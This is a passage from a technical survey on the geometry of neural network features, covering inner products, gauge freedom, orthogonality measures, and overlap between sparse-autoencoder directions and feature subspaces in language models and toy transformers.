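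The covariance-weighted product is equivalent to *whitening* the hidden states, which gives them equal variance in every direction, and then using the dot product. Whitening prevents a few high-variance directions from dominating the angles, but it amplifies directions with little variance. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) reports that in the image encoder CLIP ViT-L/14, whose embeddings have 768 dimensions, the leading 95 directions carry about two thirds of the embeddings' squared length. After whitening, they carry 95/768, or 12%. If the other directions contain mostly noise, the angles measured after whitening will mostly reflect that noise.

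The L2 product compares the values that features take on the data. In the table, these values are the dot products of the hidden states with the two directions. The L2 product also works for non-linear features. For example, x and x² are orthogonal on the data points −1, 0 and 1, because their products are −1, 0 and 1, which average to zero. They are not orthogonal on the points 0, 1 and 2, where the average is 3. Suppose a model predicts θ₁x + θ₂x² and training minimises its squared error. If x and x² are orthogonal on the data, the extra loss from moving both weights away from their best values is the sum of the extra losses from moving each one alone. This independence is useful for analysing errors, but it concerns changes to the weights and holds only for the chosen data.

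### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from concepts that can vary independently, which they call *causally separable*. For example, a word can change from English to French without changing gender ("king" to "roi"), or change gender without changing language ("king" to "queen"). Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not causally separable, because a word can't undergo both changes at once.

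Each concept has a direction in the space containing the rows of the output matrix. The gender direction is the one shared by differences such as the row for "queen" minus the row for "king". A *causal inner product* is any inner product under which the directions of causally separable concepts are orthogonal.

Finding such an inner product directly would require the directions of a very large number of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that the values of separable concepts are independent for a word picked at random from the vocabulary. For example, knowing that the word is French barely helps predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption doesn't extend to ordinary text, where French passages might mention men more often. It restricts the possible inner products but leaves d numbers undetermined. Park and colleagues set them all to 1, which gives the formula in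 the table, and acknowledge that they have no principle for preferring this choice.

If two output directions are orthogonal under this product, multiplying one of them by the matrix B given earlier produces a vector that raises its score without changing the other. Suppose the output directions are (1, 0) for gender and (0.6, 0.8) for language, which are orthogonal under this product. Adding (1, 0) to the hidden state raises the gender score by 1 and also raises the language score by 0.6. Multiplying (1, 0) by B gives (1, −0.75), and adding that instead raises the gender score by 1 and leaves the language score unchanged. Park and colleagues prove that a causal inner product turns output directions into steering directions in this way, provided there are enough separable concepts.

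Researchers estimate the product in different ways. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies it to bilingual concepts. It averages the differences between the output rows of paired words, and subtracts the mean row before whitening. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) doesn't subtract the mean, and adds a small constant to stabilise the inverse. It also reports that concept directions tend to lie away from the directions in which the output rows are largest, so the choice of weighting could considerably affect their angles.

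Near-orthogonality after whitening is weak evidence that a network has learned to separate two concepts. Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. According to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, the orthogonality found in both works appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal, and whitening can make other directions resemble them. A convincing test would need to show that separable concepts are closer to orthogonal than suitable controls, such as concepts that can't vary freely.

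### Gauge freedom

A network's outputs do not always determine the angles between directions in its hidden space. If the next layer multiplies the hidden state *h* by a matrix W, replacing *h* with D*h* and W with WD⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix D. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) calls this *gauge freedom*, a term from physics for the freedom to change a description without any observable effect.

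For example, let D double the first coordinate. The orthogonal directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. Suppose the hidden state changed by (1, 1) between two runs and the gradient is (1, 0.5). In the original coordinates, separate projections assign the whole effect of 1.5 to the first feature and nothing to the second. In the new coordinates, the change is (2, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.5), so the second feature is assigned an effect of 0.3, even though the network computes the same outputs.

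Cain applied such transformations to trained image classifiers. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, all the predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between hidden states changed by an average of 0.13. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, the cosines changed by an average of 0.05. In both networks, each hidden state kept only about eight of its ten nearest neighbours. These cosines compare the hidden states of different inputs, but the same formula applies to the angles between feature directions.

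One can change coordinates freely only when the next operation is linear. Park and colleagues describe this freedom at the last layer, where the hidden state and the output matrix can change together without affecting any probability. Normalisation in transformers, however, depends on the hidden state's length. A rotation preserves that length, but stretching one coordinate generally doesn't, so applying an arbitrary D to the residual stream may change the outputs.

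Which angles are arbitrary therefore depends on where one measures them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) examines the *queries* and *keys* that attention heads compare to determine which tokens to draw information from. In ordinary attention, queries and keys affect the output only through their dot products. One can transform all the queries by an invertible matrix and compensate in the keys, which changes the angles between queries but not the residual stream. So angles between queries can't explain the model's behaviour by themselves, but this freedom doesn't rule out an explanation based on angles in the residual stream.

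Yao and colleagues accept the objection that the angles in a trained network are facts about that specific network, but argue that researchers must check whether the angles are stable across training runs before drawing broader conclusions. Otherwise, an observed right angle may be an accident of one set of weights.

An invertible linear change of coordinates preserves the dimension of a subspace, whether it contains another, and how many dimensions the two share. It also preserves the first-order effect g · δ, because the gradient changes in a way that compensates for the change in δ, but it can change the cosine between a gradient and a feature direction. If the feature directions are linearly independent and together rebuild δ exactly, the joint fit gives the same shares in any coordinates. In the example, it assigns 1.5 to the first feature and 0 to the second both before and after the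 transformation.

Yao and colleagues show that one can transform an existing SAE along with the hidden states so that its activations stay the same. But SAE training minimises the Euclidean length of the reconstruction error, so a new SAE trained on the transformed states could learn different features.

### Across layers

Two features can be orthogonal at one layer and overlap at the next. Suppose a layer adds the second coordinate of the hidden state to the first. It leaves (1, 0) unchanged and maps (0, 1) to (1, 1), so the angle between the two directions falls from 90 to 45 degrees. This change comes from the network's computation, not from gauge freedom, which is the freedom to write the same computation in different ways.

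If only the second feature changed, δ is (0, 1) before the layer and (1, 1) after it. If the gradient after the layer is (1, 0.5), backpropagation makes it (1, 1.5) before the layer, so the total effect is 1.5 at both points. Before the layer, projecting onto each feature's direction separately correctly assigns 0 to the first feature and 1.5 to the second. After the layer, projecting onto the new directions assigns 1.0 to the first feature and 1.5 to the second, for a total of 2.5.

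A linear map preserves every right angle only if, apart from rotating or reflecting the space, it stretches all directions equally. Most layers are also non-linear, so their effect on small changes varies with the input. Two directions could remain orthogonal for one prompt but not for another. Orthogonality at layer 10 therefore doesn't justify separate projections at layer 20. A direction found at layer 10 also may not represent the same feature at layer 20, even though both hidden states have the same number of entries. Yao and colleagues argue that comparing directions across layers requires an explicit map between the layers.

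### Orthogonal, uncorrelated and independent

Orthogonal directions prevent interference, but Svozil stresses that they don't make the features statistically or causally independent. Three examples show the difference. "Additive effects" means that the effect of changing both features is the sum of the effects of changing each one alone.

| Example | Orthogonal directions? | Uncorrelated strengths? | Additive effects? |
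|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling lies along (1, 0) and an open mouth along (0, 1). They often occur together, and the output is the sum of their strengths. | Yes | No | Yes |
| The directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The strengths vary independently, and the output is a linear function of the hidden state. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The strengths vary independently, and the output is their product. | Yes | Yes | No |

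In the second example, the features' strengths are uncorrelated, but reading them by separate projection gives values with a correlation of 0.88 if both strengths have the same variance. Correlations between projections therefore don't show whether the features themselves occur together.

A network may also benefit from overlap between features that do occur together. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", whose overlap strengthens both readings when both are present. But in an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July", the overlap could produce a false reading for "December", which might cause the model to make a mistake.

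Reducing the overlap between feature directions can make interventions more precise. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) presents a small simulation in which researchers changed one underlying factor and compared the true outcome with the model's output after the corresponding intervention. The two differed less when the directions overlapped less.

But less overlap can't remove interactions that later layers create. In the third example, raising either strength from 0 to 1 while the other stays at 0 has no effect, but raising both changes the output by 1. The curvature term introduced earlier contains this interaction. If δ is the sum of two parts, δ₁ and δ₂, then

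½ δᵀHδ = ½ δ₁ᵀHδ₁ + ½ δ₂ᵀHδ₂ + δ₁ᵀHδ₂

The last term belongs to both features together. In the example it equals 1, the entire effect, even though δ₁ and δ₂ are orthogonal. Any rule that divides this term between the two features is a convention, because neither would have changed the output alone.

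## Measured angles between single feature directions

Researchers summarise the angles between feature directions in two main ways. One is to average a quantity, usually the squared cosine, over all pairs. The other is to find each direction's largest cosine with any other direction, its *nearest-neighbour cosine*, and average these values over the dictionary. The two statistics have different baselines for random directions. For the earlier example of 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine over all pairs is about 0.021, but the average nearest-neighbour cosine is about 0.08, because each nearest-neighbour cosine is the largest of 16,383 values.

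### Why the two statistics can disagree

Suppose a dictionary of this size consists of 8,192 pairs of near-duplicates, each pair with a cosine of 0.9, and is otherwise random. The average nearest-neighbour cosine is then 0.9 instead of 0.08. But the root-mean-square cosine over all pairs of directions rises only from 0.021 to 0.022, because each direction is almost perpendicular to all but one of the 16,383 others.

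A component shared by all directions can raise the average squared cosine much more than the average nearest-neighbour cosine. For example, if every direction has a component of 0.3 along one shared direction and is otherwise random, a typical pair has a cosine of about 0.09. The average squared cosine is about 20 times its value for fully random directions, while the average nearest-neighbour cosine doubles to about 0.17.

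The two statistics correspond to different mistakes in attributing an error. The average over all pairs determines the background interference when many features change at once. The nearest-neighbour cosine shows how much a feature falsely appears to change when its nearest neighbour does. In the dictionary of near-duplicates, if a feature stays the same and its partner changes by one unit, projecting onto each direction separately shows a false change of 0.9 in the feature.

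### Welch-normalised overlap

Averages from dictionaries of different sizes are hard to compare, because a larger dictionary in the same space has to overlap more. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, put them on a common scale, the *Welch-normalised overlap* (WNO):

WNO = (q − w) / (1/d − w)

Here q is the average squared cosine over all pairs, 1/d is its value for random directions in d dimensions, and w is the lowest possible value, the square of the Welch bound (or 0 if there are no more directions than dimensions). A WNO of 0 is the best possible packing, 1 matches random directions, and anything above 1 is worse than random.

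For three directions in a plane, w is 0.25 and 1/d is 0.5. Directions 120 degrees apart have a q of 0.25 and a WNO of 0. If all three are parallel, q is 1 and the WNO is 3. If two are parallel and the third is perpendicular to them, q is 1/3 and the WNO is 0.33. This scores better than random, although no method could tell the two parallel features apart. The WNO averages over pairs, so it can miss close neighbours.

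The scale becomes very sensitive for large dictionaries. When n directions outnumber the dimensions, 1/d − w is close to 1/n, so the WNO is roughly 1 plus n times the amount by which q exceeds its random value. The dictionary of near-duplicates has a WNO of 1.8, and the one with a shared component has a WNO of about 130. A value far above 1 can therefore come from a small overlap in every pair of directions.

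The result also depends on which dimensions one counts. Pertl and colleagues count only those that the features effectively use. To get this number, they divide each singular value of the matrix of feature directions by the sum of the singular values, compute the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and round up. For example, four equal singular values give 4, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.4, which rounds up to 2.

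They applied the measure to small graph neural networks, which process nodes and the links between them. In one experiment, the networks sorted chains of 20 nodes into 16 classes. As the last hidden layer widened, the WNO of the class directions approached 0, apart from a temporary rise near a width of 16. The WNO of the directions for single-node properties often stayed around 1 or higher.

In another experiment, the networks had to recognise combinations of triangles, squares, pentagons and hexagons. They had 16 dimensions, more than enough for all four features to be orthogonal, yet the features' directions at the level of single nodes often overlapped more than random ones. When the networks averaged over nodes to describe the whole graph, at least one pair of shapes had an absolute cosine above 0.9 in 44 to 88% of training runs, depending on the architecture. The closest pairs were usually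 shapes of similar size, such as triangles and squares. Pertl and colleagues explain that the networks detect such shapes from many of the same short walks through the graph. Features can therefore overlap because the network computes them in similar ways, even when it has enough dimensions to keep them orthogonal.

### Angles in sparse-autoencoder dictionaries

In early analyses that researchers posted online, SAE directions overlapped more than random ones. In an SAE for a layer of about 2,000 neurons in a small model, the squared cosine between frequently active features averaged about 0.002 over all pairs, four times the average for random directions. Another analysis measured cosines between nearest neighbours in an SAE for GPT-2 small. The largest, tenth-largest and hundredth-largest cosines were all well above those of random directions, so the excess did not come only from isolated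 pairs of near-duplicates.

*Feature Geometry*, an undated analysis on a personal website, covers the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models. For layers of Gemma 2 2B, it counts how many pairs of an SAE's 16,384 feature directions have a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1, and compares this with the count for the same number of random directions. Random directions would have only about 200 such pairs out of 134 million. The SAEs had more, with a small excess in the first and last layers and the largest excess in the middle ones.

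The analysis suggests that features overlap in the middle layers because the model is combining simple features into more complex ones. But the overlap may instead come from the SAEs, if they recover the model's features less accurately at those layers. The analysis also compared the original and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B at three layers. After tuning, the directions were slightly less evenly spread at the early and late layers, but considerably more so at the middle one.

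Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, tested whether an SAE needs directions that lie close together. They trained SAEs with 65,536 directions and added a penalty on overlap to the usual loss. To compute the penalty at each training step, they randomly divided the directions into eight groups, found each direction's largest cosine with another in its group, and averaged the squares of these values. Comparing directions only within groups saves computation, and because the groups are redrawn at each step, any two directions are sometimes compared.

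The table shows results from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, except for one column from layer 20 of Llama-3-8B. About 70 features were active per token. The ReLU SAE is the kind Bricken and colleagues used. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of tokens, and OrtSAE adds the penalty to BatchTopK. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, so that the smallest learns broad features. *Explained variance* is the share of hidden-state variance that the SAE reconstructs. The last row gives calculated baselines for random directions.

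| SAE | Average nearest-neighbour cosine, Gemma | Average nearest-neighbour cosine, Llama | Explained variance, Gemma | Absorption rate, Gemma | Composition rate, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.549 | 0.517 | 0.784 | 0.371 | 0.527 |
| BatchTopK | 0.354 | 0.327 | 0.843 | 0.220 | 0.490 |
| Matryoshka | 0.148 | 0.149 | 0.811 | 0.015 | 0.349 |
| OrtSAE | 0.112 | 0.107 | 0.836 | 0.095 | 0.340 |
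| Random directions | about 0.09 | about 0.07 | – | – | – |

The penalty reduced the average nearest-neighbour cosine to about a third of its value in BatchTopK, close to random, but explained variance fell by less than one percentage point. Two dictionaries with very different angles can therefore reconstruct the same hidden states almost equally well, so a good reconstruction doesn't determine the angles between a network's features.

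An average cosine of 0.354 is large enough to distort separate projections, but a joint fit of two directions with that cosine would still be stable, since 1 − 0.354² is about 0.87. The average can also hide pairs that are nearly parallel.

The penalty and the reported averages both use signed cosines, so neither accounts for pairs of features that point in opposite directions. These pairs also interfere, but with the opposite sign. Toy networks sometimes give opposite directions to features that rarely occur together.

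### Absorption and composition

*Feature absorption* happens when an SAE's direction for a specific feature also covers part of a more general one. For example, an SAE may learn a direction for "starts with E" that is active on every word beginning with E except "elephant", which has its own direction. Suppose the network represents "starts with E" along (1, 0) and "elephant" along (0, 1), so that the hidden state for "elephant" is (1, 1). Reconstructing that state from those two directions takes a total activation of 2, but a single direction along (0.71, 0.71) takes only 1.41, so the sparsity penalty is lower. The SAE's directions for "starts with E" and "elephant" then have a cosine of 0.71, although the network's own are orthogonal.

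This can also cause errors to be traced to the wrong source. If the model wrongly claims that "elephant" starts with another letter, the SAE's "starts with E" feature is inactive both before and after the mistake, so an attribution based on the SAE's activations would have to assign any change in the first letter to the "elephant" feature or to the reconstruction error.

*Feature composition* merges independent features. An SAE may use one direction for "red square" instead of separate directions for "red" and "square". If the network's directions for "red" and "square" are orthogonal and equally strong, the merged direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each.

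At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, OrtSAE reduced absorption by 65% and composition by 15% compared with BatchTopK. It also separated some merged features. For example, one BatchTopK direction active only on the word "Queen" was approximately a combination of two OrtSAE directions, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles in general. The penalty improved results on one test of targeted interventions and left results on another about the same.

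The composition rate partly measures the angles themselves. To calculate it, Korznikov and colleagues train a second SAE to rebuild the directions of the first, using a dictionary a quarter of the size and four active directions at a time. The rate rises with the variance that the second SAE explains. Overlapping directions are easier to rebuild from shared parts, so a penalty on overlap should lower the rate even if the new directions match the network's features no better. Even if the first SAE's directions were all orthogonal, the second could explain about 25% of the variance by copying a quarter of them.

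Absorption is the more independent test, because it checks whether a feature is active on the words where it should be. Matryoshka had much less absorption than OrtSAE, even though its average nearest-neighbour cosine was higher.

### Overlap between related meanings

Some overlap may come from how the network itself organises related concepts. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) compared the geometry of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B with a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, who rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. Each word received an average of 24 ratings per scale. For each of 32 scales, they built a *semantic axis* by taking the difference between the hidden states of the two words in each of ten antonym pairs, then averaging those differences.

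The projections of the words onto these axes correlated with the human ratings, with coefficients from just above 0.3 to over 0.8. If respondents tended to give the same words high ratings on two scales, the corresponding axes tended to have a high cosine, meaning a small angle between them.

Kozlowski and Boutyline used principal component analysis to measure how much the 32 axes overlap overall. If the axes were orthogonal and equally long, any three components would explain 9.4% of their variance. The first three explained more than 45% in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one. If the axes have equal length and their mean is not subtracted, 45% implies a root-mean-square cosine of at least 0.22 over all pairs, compared with 0.018 for random directions in the smaller model's 3,072 dimensions.

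The Welch-normalised overlap (WNO) for these axes depends heavily on the number of dimensions counted. Under the same assumptions, it is at least 148 with all 3,072 dimensions and about 1.5 with only the 32 that the axes can span. Both values are worse than random, but the first is so high mostly because the axes occupy a small part of the whole space.

These overlaps are large enough to affect what the models write. Kozlowski and Boutyline scaled one axis to a third of the length of a word's hidden states, added it to them, and asked the model to place the word on a different scale. For example, steering "piano" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to call it "soft". The effect on the other scale was roughly proportional to the cosine between the two axes. Both this effect and the effect of each axis on its own scale were smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model.

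They argue that the overlaps carry information about meaning and could be useful. For instance, if features such as "safe" and "true" lie near the same small subspace, researchers might be able to monitor them together. Shi and colleagues describe a similar benefit in toy networks, as in the earlier example of "Christmas" and "December". A method that forces such features apart could remove structure the network uses.

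However, the axes are differences of means, so they can overlap even when the network's own directions are orthogonal, as with smiles and open mouths. The spillover shows that the measured axes have combined effects, but it doesn't show whether the network's own features overlap. Using ten antonym pairs per axis should average out the quirks of individual words, but not an association that most of the pairs share.

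### The output matrix

The rows of a language model's output matrix avoid some of these problems because they are part of the network, so no one has to estimate them with an SAE or choose examples. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) treats each token as a feature and its row as the feature's direction. It reports the average squared cosine over all pairs of rows in OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters.

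The average squared cosine was roughly 1/d, the value expected for random directions, where d is the width of the hidden state. Doubling the width therefore roughly halves the average squared cosine and reduces the typical cosine by about 30%. Liu and colleagues describe the data as quite noisy and did not fit a line to them.

These results don't show whether the rows are arranged better or worse than random ones. With 50,000 tokens in 768 dimensions, the lowest possible average is only 1.5% below the random value. An average 10% above random would give a WNO of about 7.5, but that difference would be hard to see among noisy points.

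The overall average can also hide differences between common and rare tokens. Liu and colleagues trained toy networks in which some features occurred much more often than others. The most frequent features had average overlaps close to the Welch bound. The rarer ones overlapped more, and in some networks their average squared cosine was close to 1. If the same is true of language models, separate projections would be least reliable for rare tokens, but Liu and colleagues did not measure frequent and rare tokens separately in those models.

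The near-random average is consistent with the strong overlap between semantic axes, because most pairs of tokens are largely unrelated, whereas Kozlowski and Boutyline chose scales that people often associate. The features that might have caused a given mistake are also likely to be related to each other. "Sydney" and "Canberra" may have rows with a much higher cosine than a typical pair of tokens, so the average over the vocabulary is a poor estimate of how much these two interfere.

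Output rows are relevant to error signals because the gradient of the loss at the last hidden state is a weighted sum of them. But each row represents a token at the final layer, so a layer 10 feature such as "largest city" may not have a corresponding row.

### From the dictionary to the network

The angles between features in an SAE's dictionary can differ from those in the network. Absorption and composition create overlap between features that are separate in the network. Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE can also split one of the network's features into several directions. If two of these lie 15 degrees on either side of the original, their cosine is 0.87, and they appear as two strongly overlapping features in a nearest-neighbour measurement. An orthogonality penalty can have the opposite effect, separating directions that overlap in the network.

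The random baseline also matters, because hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. Random vectors with the same uneven spread would overlap more than vectors spread evenly over the whole space. With the uneven spread of CLIP's embeddings, described earlier, their average squared cosine would be at least about 0.005, nearly four times the usual baseline of 1/768. Part of the excess in SAE dictionaries could therefore come from the overall shape of the hidden states rather than from relations between particular features.

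In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, who had earlier developed OrtSAE, tested how well SAEs recover known features. They generated artificial hidden states from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and target number of active features. When all features were equally frequent, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, matched 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8. TopK, which activates exactly the same number of features for every input, recovered 99.9%.

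Real features vary in frequency, so the researchers also ran a version of the test in which some features were much more common than others. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three types recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Most of the angles in those three types' dictionaries were between directions that matched no real feature.

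They then trained SAEs on hidden states from language models but restricted how far the directions could move from their random starting points. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 directions at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In the second column, every direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. In the third, the directions stayed fixed and were random, but with the same covariance as the hidden states.

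| Evaluation | Fully trained | Kept near random start | Fixed random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 |
| Predicting a concept from one SAE feature | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 |

A language model's descriptions of features also predicted when they were active almost as accurately for the restricted SAE (88%) as for the fully trained one (90%). Yet a direction kept near a random starting point is extremely unlikely to match any particular feature of the network. Korznikov and colleagues put the probability that any of the 73,728 directions could get close enough to a given feature's direction in 2,304 dimensions at less than 10⁻³¹⁵. They suggest that the encoder compensates by choosing useful combinations from a large set of nearly random directions, but they do not claim to have confirmed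 this.

The directions in fully trained SAEs may also stay fairly close to their starting points for part of training. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its directions had hardly moved. Near-random angles in a dictionary can therefore be left over from initialisation, so they need not mean that the network spreads its features evenly.

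Moderate movement can also create substantial overlap. Suppose two directions start at right angles and both tilt towards a third direction, perpendicular to them, until each has a cosine of 0.8 with its original direction. Their cosine with each other is then 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, which is about the average nearest-neighbour cosine of the BatchTopK dictionary for Gemma. A cosine of this size doesn't by itself show that training has found two related features.

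Across three layers from two language models, fully trained SAEs still explained significantly more variance than the restricted versions in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better at predicting concepts in 21 of 30 and at changing facts in 20 of 30. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations rather than a rejection of SAEs.

Earlier work found that SAEs are highly sensitive to their random initialisation, and that SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features. A partial check would be to train several SAEs from different initialisations and measure angles only between directions that most of them learn. This would remove many directions that depend on the initialisation, but not necessarily those caused by absorption or composition, because training pushes every SAE to use fewer active features.

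## Measured overlap between larger subspaces

Researchers who train a network on data they designed know which features it should represent, so they don't have to rely on an SAE's dictionary. They can find the subspace for each feature and measure the angles between a handful of subspaces instead of thousands of directions. Little of this work examines model errors directly.

### The random baseline

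Two random 10-dimensional subspaces of a 1,000-dimensional space overlap by 0.01 on average, according to the k/d rule given earlier. If the subspaces differ in size, k is the dimension of the larger subspace.

An observed overlap of 0.01 would mean that two such subspaces are nearly orthogonal, but it would not be evidence that training had separated them. Separate projections would still be inexact, because the largest cosine between two random subspaces of this size is nearly 0.2. For some changes within one subspace, projecting onto the other would falsely show almost a fifth of the change.

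The overlap between random subspaces also varies, with a standard deviation of about √2/d when k is much smaller than d. For 10-dimensional subspaces of a 1,000-dimensional space, the standard deviation is 0.0014, which is small compared with the average overlap of 0.01. For planes in 128 dimensions, it is 0.011, about 70% of the average of 0.016.

The baseline, like the Welch-normalised overlap, depends on which dimensions are counted. If hidden states vary along only 12 of their 120 dimensions, two random planes within those 12 overlap by 2/12, or 0.17, whereas two random planes in the whole space overlap by 2/120, or 0.017.

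### Factored representations

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences generated by five hidden processes, or *factors*, running in parallel. Three of the factors have three hidden states each. At every step, each of these factors keeps its state with a probability of 0.7 or moves to one of the other two, then emits one of three symbols, which matches its new state 60% of the time. The other two factors follow rules borrowed from quantum mechanics. Each has a state that is a point on a disc and emits one of four symbols. Each combination of five symbols, one from each factor, is a single token, so there are 432 tokens. The network receives only the token's number, with no indication that five factors exist.

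To predict the next token, the network needs to estimate the factors' current states from the tokens so far. For a three-state factor this takes two numbers, because the three probabilities add up to 1. A point on a disc also takes two numbers. Tracking the five factors separately therefore requires 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states requires 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

The 10 numbers are enough if the factors' states are independent given the tokens. Suppose two factors have two states each, and their first states have probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. Multiplying gives the probabilities of the four combinations, which are 0.18, 0.72, 0.02 and 0.08. If the states were correlated given the tokens, those two numbers would not determine the four probabilities.

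Before training, 95% of the variance in the hidden states was spread over about 100 of their 120 dimensions. After training, it took up 11. A factored representation would take up 10 dimensions and a joint one 135. A 120-dimensional network is too small for the joint representation, but networks with 480 dimensions also tended to learn the factored one.

Shai and colleagues describe two ways to find each factor's subspace. In the *vary-one* method, they fix the symbols of four factors and generate many sequences for the fifth. They subtract the average hidden state for each fixed setting, pool the results over many settings and apply PCA. The leading components span the varying factor's subspace. Varying one factor alone is hard when factors influence one another, so the second method fits a linear regression from the hidden states to the correct estimates for all five factors. Each factor's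 regression coefficients define its subspace. They point out that an accurate regression doesn't imply orthogonality, because a linear readout can also recover features from overlapping subspaces.

They then measured the overlap between the vary-one subspaces. The subspaces overlapped substantially before training. During training, the overlap fell markedly for all ten pairs of factors, but only in each factor's first two components, which hold most of its variance. Because the comparison is with untrained networks, not with the 0.017 overlap expected of random planes, it shows that training separates the factors, but not that their subspaces overlap less than random planes would.

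Another test compares the subspaces' total dimension when counted separately with their dimension when pooled. After training, the five factors needed 14 dimensions counted separately and 12 pooled, while before training the separate total had far exceeded the pooled one. Shai and colleagues treat equal totals as a sign of orthogonality, but the totals are equal whenever the subspaces are linearly independent. For example, the lines along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a total dimension of 2 whether counted separately or pooled, yet the cosine between them is 0.6. Equal totals therefore justify fitting the subspaces jointly, but not projecting onto each one separately.

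The separation begins before the first layer. The trained embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, has about 12 non-negligible singular values, as expected if the network had learned the symbols behind each token. The three factors with three symbols would take two dimensions each, and the two factors with four symbols would take three each.

### Factors that are not independent

Shai and colleagues then made each factor's behaviour depend on the symbols of the factors before it. Anyone who knew the tokens could still track each factor separately without losing information. The hidden states again shrank to 10 dimensions.

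They replaced some tokens with random ones to make the factored representation inadequate. A token that looks implausible for factor 1 is probably noise, so the network should also discount it as evidence about factor 2. The best estimates for different factors are then correlated, and 10 numbers can't capture them fully.

Even when half of the tokens were random, the networks still went through a stage of about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. They later expanded into more dimensions, which reduced the loss. With up to 5% noise, they barely departed from the factored form. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a bias towards factoring. The evidence from the dependent and noisy data consists of dimension counts and recovered estimates, so it supports compactness more directly than orthogonality.

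Older recurrent networks showed a weaker version of the effect. One with 32 dimensions used about 10 of them, but one with 64 used about 16.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) compared a subspace for familiar tasks with one for unfamiliar tasks. In one experiment, each task is a biased die and each sequence is a series of rolls. In another, each task is a *Markov chain*, a table of probabilities for the next symbol given the current one. A third uses linear regression. Three main tasks supply 90% of the training sequences, and up to 1,024 minor tasks supply the rest.

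A network can predict the next roll by recognising one of the dice from training or by counting how often each face has come up. Only counting works on a new die. The networks mostly relied on recognition when there were few minor tasks and shifted towards counting when there were many. The shift happened because each minor task then had less training data. When each minor task's share of the data stayed constant, networks continued to rely on recognition with as many as 256 minor tasks.

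For each of the three main tasks, Yan and colleagues computed a *task vector*, the average hidden state for that task minus the average over all three. The three vectors add up to zero, so they span a plane. As the number of minor tasks grew, the hidden states for unfamiliar tasks moved almost entirely out of this plane.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this alone is weak evidence, because a random subspace would also be nearly orthogonal to the plane. So in the Markov experiment with 1,024 minor tasks, they searched the full hidden-state space for the two directions that most affected the loss on unfamiliar tasks. They also trained a linear probe to find where the network represented the symbol statistics of unfamiliar sequences. The table compares both subspaces with the task plane. The hidden states have 128 dimensions, and the random values come from 2,000 random subspaces.

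| Layer | Overlap of the directions that affect the loss | Overlap of the probe's subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.145 | 0.912 |
| 1 | 0.079 | 0.849 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.837 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.083 |
| Random, average | 0.016 | 0.05 to 0.08 |

In the trained network, the directions that affect the loss are about as orthogonal to the task plane as random ones from layer 2 onwards. Earlier, between training steps 15 and 3,000, their overlap with the plane at a middle layer was 0.08 to 0.14, five to nine times the random average, and the largest cosine reached 0.50. As the network learned to estimate from the sequence, the overlap fell to between 0.014 and 0.026, roughly the random average.

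At layer 2, the probe's subspace contains almost the whole task plane, while the directions that affect the loss are nearly orthogonal to that plane. Yan and colleagues explain that the network also represents, within the task plane, which familiar tasks an unfamiliar one resembles. A probe detects this information whether or not the prediction depends on it. Someone attributing an error on an unfamiliar task could therefore find heavy overlap or almost none at this layer, depending on whether they defined the subspace with a probe or by its effect on the loss.

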